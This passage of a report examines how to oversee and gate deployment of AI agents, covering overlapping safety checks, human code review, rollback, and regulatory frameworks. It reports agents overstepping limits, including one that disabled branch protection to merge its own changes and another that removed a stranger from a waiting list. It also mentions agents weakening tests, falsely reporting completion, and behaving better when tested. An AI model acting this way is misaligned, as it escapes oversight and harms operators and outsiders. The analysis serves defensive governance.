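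The hidden-harm tasks suit Caper's design, and the auto mode in this comparison used an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's. On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper's advantage was smaller but still clear: harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode. However, agents completed only 48.6% of these tasks safely with Caper, compared with 57.4% when nothing reviewed them. Neither test included a tool that behaves well in a sandbox but badly afterwards.

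### When two checks miss the same cases

If one check isn't good enough, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are harmful and each of two checks misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the share of all actions that are harmful and get through is

$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0002 = 0.02\%.$$

If both checks miss the same cases, the second check achieves nothing and harm passes at $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.2\%$, ten times as often. The second check's benefit depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches. If it catches half, harm passes at 0.1%.

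Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this, because the company reports how far the two kinds of approval overlapped. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Requiring both approvals would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. In the example with 2% harmful actions, the rate at which harm passes would fall from 0.22% to 0.21%.

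Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. Anthropic partly designs for this by having one model scan web pages and files for malicious instructions before the agent reads them, while the classifier that judges the agent's actions never receives that text. Caper's report of a command's effects also provides information that a second reading of the command wouldn't.

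Retries increase the chance that a harmful action gets through. If a check misses 10% of harmful actions and a blocked agent tries three different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 27%, assuming the misses are independent. This is a good reason to hand the task to a person after a few blocks.

All such calculations also assume that the agent's actions reach the checks, but outside tests in 2026 found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its internal agents.

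### Reviewing large volumes of finished work

People can review an agent's finished work instead of approving each action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. This code passed the visible checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

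The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Each task was a single function, so real changes would take much longer. A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between.

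Better displays may not make people more accurate when they oversee agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers get less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards all code.

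Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people comment more when they want something changed, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality.

Figures on how much agent code gets reviewed can also mislead. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests on GitHub. But in projects where they could compare agents with people, a human reviewer took part in about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. A larger share of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, so the similar rates don't show that reviewers checked both kinds of work equally closely.

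Human review of agents' code may be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human changes. However, 40% of agents' pull requests had no reviewer except the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests with only one such insider. The comparison between agents and people reverses depending on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

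A recorded approval may not mean that a person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied a startup where Manji is the technical lead. After the company began enforcing a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change, 263 changes went into the main code. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but did not record which.

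Agents with that account could also change the rule. Before enforcement became permanent, one agent turned it off for administrators, merged nine changes with its helpers, and then turned enforcement back on. Manji recommends giving agents separate identities that cannot give a required approval or change the protections. Written instructions were a weak substitute for technical controls. Of the 45 standing corrections the company gave its agents, only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism.

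Even careful teams can struggle to review the volume of work. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck. After the company introduced automated review, the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. People still gave the final approval. The increase shows that many changes had received little scrutiny before, though it doesn't measure how many bugs were caught.

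If agents could identify their doubtful results, people could save time by reviewing only those. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company short of reviewers should therefore measure how much review an agent needs, as well as how often it succeeds.

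### What rollback can undo

Rollback replaces the current state of a system with a saved one. It works well for code because version-control software keeps every earlier version and the team controls all the files involved. It can't undo changes to anything outside the saved copy, such as what a customer has read or the balance of someone else's bank account.

| Action | What the company can do afterwards | What remains |
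|---|---|---|
| Code change | Restore the earlier version | Anything the faulty code did while it ran |
| Deleted data | Restore a separate backup | Loss of anything newer than the backup |
| Leaked password | Replace it | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Leaked customer data | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies and knowledge of the contents |
| Sent message | Send a correction | The recipient has read it and may have acted on it |
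| Payment | Ask for a refund or dispute it | The outcome depends on the recipient or the bank |

Even a code change is only partly reversible once it's live. If a bug overcharges customers for an hour, restoring the old code stops new overcharges but doesn't return anyone's money.

Recovery also depends on noticing the error in time. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and let it undo them. In the hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. When damage is gradual, such as small errors building up in a document, the last good copy may be gone before anyone looks for it.

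An action that can't be undone has to be checked before it takes effect. Caper's sandbox blocks network connections for this reason, so if a command tries to send a password, the reviewer finds out while the password is still in the sandbox. An office agent could similarly prepare payments without submitting them and hold emails in a queue for an hour, where they can still be deleted. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the queue before the hour is up.

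## Deciding when an agent may be deployed

Safeguards reduce the harm from failures, but at each deployment gate someone still has to decide whether an agent's test results and safeguards together are good enough for a particular job. AI developers already have gates for their models, and governments have started to write rules and advice for agents. But the strictest gates mostly concern catastrophic harm, and few of them test whether an agent does ordinary work reliably.

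### What developers' gates test

OpenAI's release policy, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these areas because their risks were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A model that reaches the "High" level in any area must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development.

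An agent that pays the wrong refund one time in twenty is far from meeting these criteria. Long-range autonomy is more relevant here, but in 2025 OpenAI listed it only as an area for further research. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds loss of control to the risks the company estimates before deployment, alongside weapons and hacking. Focusing on such risks makes sense for a developer, which can test whether a model helps people build weapons but can't foresee every job customers will give it. A model's release is therefore weak evidence that it will do those jobs well.

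These gates sometimes halt work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader process. A model starts in isolated research environments, then goes to OpenAI's staff for practical work, and finally to customers. It needs a safety review to advance to each new stage. Reviewers consider whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

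This is the closest any large developer comes to an approval step for deploying agents, because it considers what the agent can access as well as the model. But OpenAI can't review its customers' setups. For example, no developer's review would have covered the access token or the backups at PocketOS.

### Binding rules and voluntary advice

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal reliability requirement. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this.

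Article 15 sets no numerical minimum, so a provider has to argue that its own figure is appropriate. The article leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

The requirement isn't in force yet either. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. The European Commission calls such standards voluntary but decisive for legal certainty, because companies use them to learn what to do and authorities to learn what to check. In July 2026, the EU published a regulation amending the Act, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the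 Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Most coding agents, security scanners and shopping agents probably fall into neither group. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they bind the model's developer, not a company that gives an agent access to its database.

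American and Singaporean guidance fits agents much better but is voluntary. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, released joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). Its main advice is to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies also advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature (quoted by ASIS International).

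In October the US standards agency NIST, with CISA and the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks, but that other users can apply them too. The practices call for a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and the work should start or resume only once the organisation's leadership is satisfied. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm containment before agents go back to work. That advice would have applied to OpenAI's decision to resume its security tests in July.

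NIST also published principles for agents' identities in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should get involved as the stakes rise. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. Contracts can still make such advice a requirement. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agent standards, including methods for testing and assurance, may influence what customers demand from suppliers.

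The most detailed guidance for companies that use agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA separates what makes a failure worse from what makes it more likely. Failures are worse when the agent has access to sensitive data or its actions are hard to reverse. For example, an agent can reschedule a meeting it set for the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to an outside party. Failures are more likely when the task is complex or the agent is free to choose every step. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence each kind of work needs.

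### Proposals for minimum scores

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues have proposed minimum scores that would rise as human review decreases. They expanded on the proposal in March 2026 in a submission to the US government, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The minimum scores would cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and would depend on how the agent is used. For example, a customer-service agent that handles money would need higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant.

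The submission gives no pass mark for either example, which is understandable because a sensible one depends on how much damage a failure would do and how often the agent does the task. The researchers ask NIST to match reliability requirements to settings such as healthcare and finance.

Their suggested model is IEC 61508, an engineering standard with four "safety integrity levels". The worse a failure would be, the higher the level the protective equipment must meet. For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency, each level's limit on the probability of failure when needed is a tenth of the limit for the level below. The last column of the table shows how many independent tests without a failure would support each limit with 95% confidence.

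| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed must be below | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

(Rabanser and colleagues quote 1 in 100,000 for level 4, which is the bottom of that level's range.)

IEC 61508 applies a level to the protective equipment rather than the whole plant, which is probably the most useful idea in the standard for anyone deploying agents. A company will rarely manage 30,000 realistic tests of an agent doing office work, but it can easily run 30,000 tests of the ordinary software that refuses payments over $100. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task out of 100, and the software wrongly allows one such payment in 10,000, a forbidden payment goes through about once in a million tasks. This assumes the agent is no more likely to attempt the payments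 the software misses than other forbidden payments.

### Building a gate

Each deployment approval should cover one combination of agent, scaffold, type of task and permissions. "Claude may do engineering work" is too broad to test, but "This version of Claude Code, with these settings, may edit the website but not the customer database" is specific enough to test and makes it clear when the approval no longer applies.

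The company then decides how much evidence that combination needs, based on how severe a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the agent does without review. Before an agent took over its internal IT requests, Dayos, a company that sells business automation, scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, according to a case study that IMDA published.

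| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live software releases, security changes | Nothing |

The method is good, but Dayos's idea of reversibility is too broad. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, it can reset the password again, but a reviewer who notices two weeks later can't take back what the impostor has read. The case study also reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the tiers worked.

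Once the agent has passed its tests, it should start under supervision, with a person approving each consequential action and counting every correction as a failure. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because these figures can show when reviewers are approving actions out of habit. A company could also plant errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and six real ones in the same batch, the batch probably contained about ten real errors.

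After that, the agent can get more freedom in stages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, but only for non-critical systems that held less data. At first the agents couldn't connect to outside tools. While staff used the agents, GovTech built central monitoring and a list of approved tools. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, and contractors will follow. Adding users, tools and systems separately makes it easier to find the cause of a new kind of failure.

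Some agents should stay at an early stage permanently. At Bank of Singapore, agents read clients' financial documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from, but staff check every memo and make all the decisions. This saves work even if the agents aren't reliable enough to decide alone.

An agent should go back through part of the gate when something changes. IMDA lists triggers such as a new model, different tools, a change in the business or worse performance. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as prompt refinements and a full review for model updates or greater autonomy. Treating prompt changes as minor is risky, though. In Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, stating the permissions in the prompt stopped Claude Code from overstepping, so someone who removed that sentence while tidying the prompt could undo most of the protection. It would be safer to rerun a fixed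 set of tests after every change and save the full review for larger ones.

The company should also decide in advance what will make it withdraw the agent. It should do so after one severe failure, or after one attempt at a severe action that a safeguard blocked. Ordinary failures need a threshold, because even a reliable agent will fail more often in some months by chance. Suppose a company approves an agent with a 5% failure rate, reviews 100 results a month, and suspends the agent if ten or more are wrong. If the failure rate stays at 5%, the company will suspend the agent unnecessarily in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 15%, the company will suspend it in about 94% of months.

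### Two hundred database changes a month

Suppose a company wants an agent to make 200 database changes a month unsupervised. It has tested the agent on 299 independent changes without a severe failure, such as deleting customer records. This supports the claim that severe failures occur in less than 1% of changes, with 95% confidence.

At a failure rate of 1%, the company could expect two severe failures a month, with an 87% chance of at least one. The company doesn't know the true rate, which may be much lower, since 1% is only the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test. At 0.1%, for example, it could expect one severe failure about every five months.

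More testing helps slowly. To show that severe failures would happen less than once a year, the company would need about 7,200 clean runs, which is three years of its own database changes. Whether it should approve the agent therefore depends mostly on whether it can recover. The expected number of lasting losses per month is

$$N \times q \times b,$$

where $N$ is the number of changes, $q$ is the chance of a severe failure and $b$ is the chance that recovery fails. The table uses the worst case of $q = 1\%$.

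| Backups | Chance that recovery fails | Lasting losses in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| On the same volume as the database | Close to 100% | 2 a month |
| Separate, but nobody has ever restored one | Unknown | Anywhere up to 2 a month |
| Separate, and 29 of 29 test restores worked | Below 10% | 1 every 5 months |
| Separate, and 299 of 299 test restores worked | Below 1% | 1 every 4 years |

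An untested backup provides almost no assurance, because companies often find out only when they restore it that a file is missing or a password no longer works. Test restores are easy to automate, so 299 of them may take less effort than 299 realistic tests of the agent. The agent's account must not have access to the backups.

In the first two rows, the agent should only propose changes for a person to apply. In the last row, the company could reasonably let it work alone on data that people can do without for an hour or two. The third row is less clear and depends on what a lost database would cost. Six months of supervised use without a severe failure would give the company 1,200 more clean changes. That would lower the worst case for severe failures from 1% to about 0.2%, and the third row's lasting losses to about one every two years.

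Hourly backups are much better than daily ones here, since a restore loses anything newer than the backup. The calculation leaves out harm that a restore can't undo, such as leaked data.

### Gates for four kinds of work

The same reasoning leads to quite different gates for a code change, a security scan, a payment and a day-long task.

| Work | Evidence before wider use | Freedom the agent could earn | Reason to suspend it |
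|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Hidden tests, maintainers' verdicts on a sample, and a practice rollback | Releasing small changes to a few users first | A rollback fails, or the agent weakens a test |
| Security scan | Share of known flaws found, and number of false reports on the company's own code | Confirming flaws in an isolated copy | Any attempt to reach an outside system |
| Payment | Tests of the spending limit on every payment method, then supervised purchases | Small payments to approved sellers | Any payment outside the user's instructions |
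| Day-long unattended task | Shorter runs, plus as many full-length runs as the company can afford | Working on a separate copy, with a person accepting the result | A false report of completion, or an attempt to get more access |

Before a company deploys an agent to scan for security flaws, it needs strict requirements for what the agent can access. The requirements for how many flaws it catches can be looser if the company keeps its existing reviews, because a flaw the agent misses then leaves the company no worse off than before. They would have to be much stricter if the company planned to replace those reviews. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar official advice that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature.

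For payments and other personal errands, a spending limit isn't enough. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a personal agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. No money was involved, so the gate also has to identify actions that affect other people.

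Few companies can run enough day-long tasks to show that an agent has a high success rate, so it makes more sense to limit the damage a failure can do. For example, a company can give the agent a copy of the files and no way to contact anyone outside, so that the worst likely result is a wasted day.

### Objections to gating

Delaying deployment can be expensive. If each of the 200 database changes takes a person half an hour at $80 an hour, doing them by hand costs $8,000 a month. Waiting to use a security agent can be worse, because attackers may find the flaws first. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow the release of its models.

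A company should therefore compare the cost of waiting with the cost of failure. Suppose a lost database costs $50,000. With backups on the same volume, the worst case is $100,000 of losses a month, so approving the agent to save $8,000 a month would be reckless. With 29 successful test restores, the worst case is $10,000 a month, which is close to the savings. Since the true failure rate is probably lower, some companies would sensibly go ahead. With 299 successful restores, the worst case is $1,000 a month, and further delay would be hard to justify. Approving the agent in stages also reduces the cost of waiting, because a supervised agent already saves some of the work.

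People also make mistakes, which is a good reason to measure the human error rate and use it as the starting point for judging an agent. If an agent makes fewer and milder mistakes than people do at the same job, a company shouldn't reject it for failing to reach 99.9% reliability.

But an agent and a group of employees can have the same average error rate and still carry different risks. Suppose each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of misreading a new refund rule. On average one of them will, and colleagues will probably notice that this person's refunds look different. If one agent with the same 1% chance handles all the refunds, a misreading will make every affected refund wrong until somebody notices. Agents also work faster than anyone can intervene, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. Organisations are still legally responsible for what their agents tell people, according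 to Princeton University, which cites a 2024 case against Air Canada.

Another objection is that people can game a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies could use a good score to justify deploying too early. A vendor could also game the test without changing the agent. If an agent fails exactly 1% of the time, a vendor that repeated the 299-run test 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one result with no failures, and could publish only that result. The vendor could also choose easy tasks or define "severe" very narrowly.

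Companies can make a deployment threshold harder to game by fixing the tasks, the number of runs and the definition of failure in advance, keeping some of the tasks secret, and requiring vendors to report every attempt. These measures don't fully solve the problem, especially with models that behave better when they recognise a test. So an agent that passes should move only to the next stage, where the company can compare its test results with its record at work. Even a threshold that can be gamed is better than none, because without one a vendor wouldn't have to meet any standard.

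The most persuasive objection is that real use can reveal some failures that tests can't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff had limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks, they found new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. A gate that required complete evidence before any real use would have prevented the company from finding these failures this way.

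This is a strong argument against doing all the testing before deployment, but it still supports approving deployment in stages. OpenAI learned from the failures because it restricted access to the model and could pause it. Developers learn much less from supervised use if nobody records the errors, and methods for tracking AI systems after deployment are still immature. NIST held three workshops on the subject and heard repeated calls for more guidance, including on field studies and incident monitoring (NIST, 2026). Real use is also the wrong way to learn about failures that harm outsiders or can't be undone, so agents should be tested for those in simulations first.

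### Who sets the gate and who checks it

The company that uses an agent should normally set the requirements for deploying it, because the company knows what the agent can access and what harm a failure would do. The developer should supply its test results, including the number of attempts and the test conditions, but the company has to test its own permissions and backups. IMDA counts limited visibility into an outside supplier's agent as a risk in itself, so a developer that won't share its results should expect customers to give its agent fewer permissions.

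A company has less reason to be careful when other people bear the harm. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no say in whether somebody else used an agent, and neither did Hugging Face. Regulators should therefore set minimum requirements for work that could seriously harm outsiders. Article 15 will do this for some uses, although the word "appropriate" won't mean much until the technical standards are published. Voluntary guidance is probably enough for reversible work inside one company.

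Whoever approves an agent shouldn't be the person whose project depends on launching it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about moving models between stages, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed. This shows that the committee uses its power, but not whether two requests were enough.

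On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to assess whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

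These terms look better than those for METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve before publication. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The agreements also cover OpenAI's models and safeguards, not what customers do with them.

A bank or hospital that gives an agent high-risk work could hire an auditor on similar terms. The auditor would need to see failed runs, blocked actions and restore tests as well as final scores. It should also be free to tell the board if it disagrees with the approval. A small business letting an agent edit its website doesn't need an auditor, but it should have someone other than the agent's operator restore a backup before the agent starts.
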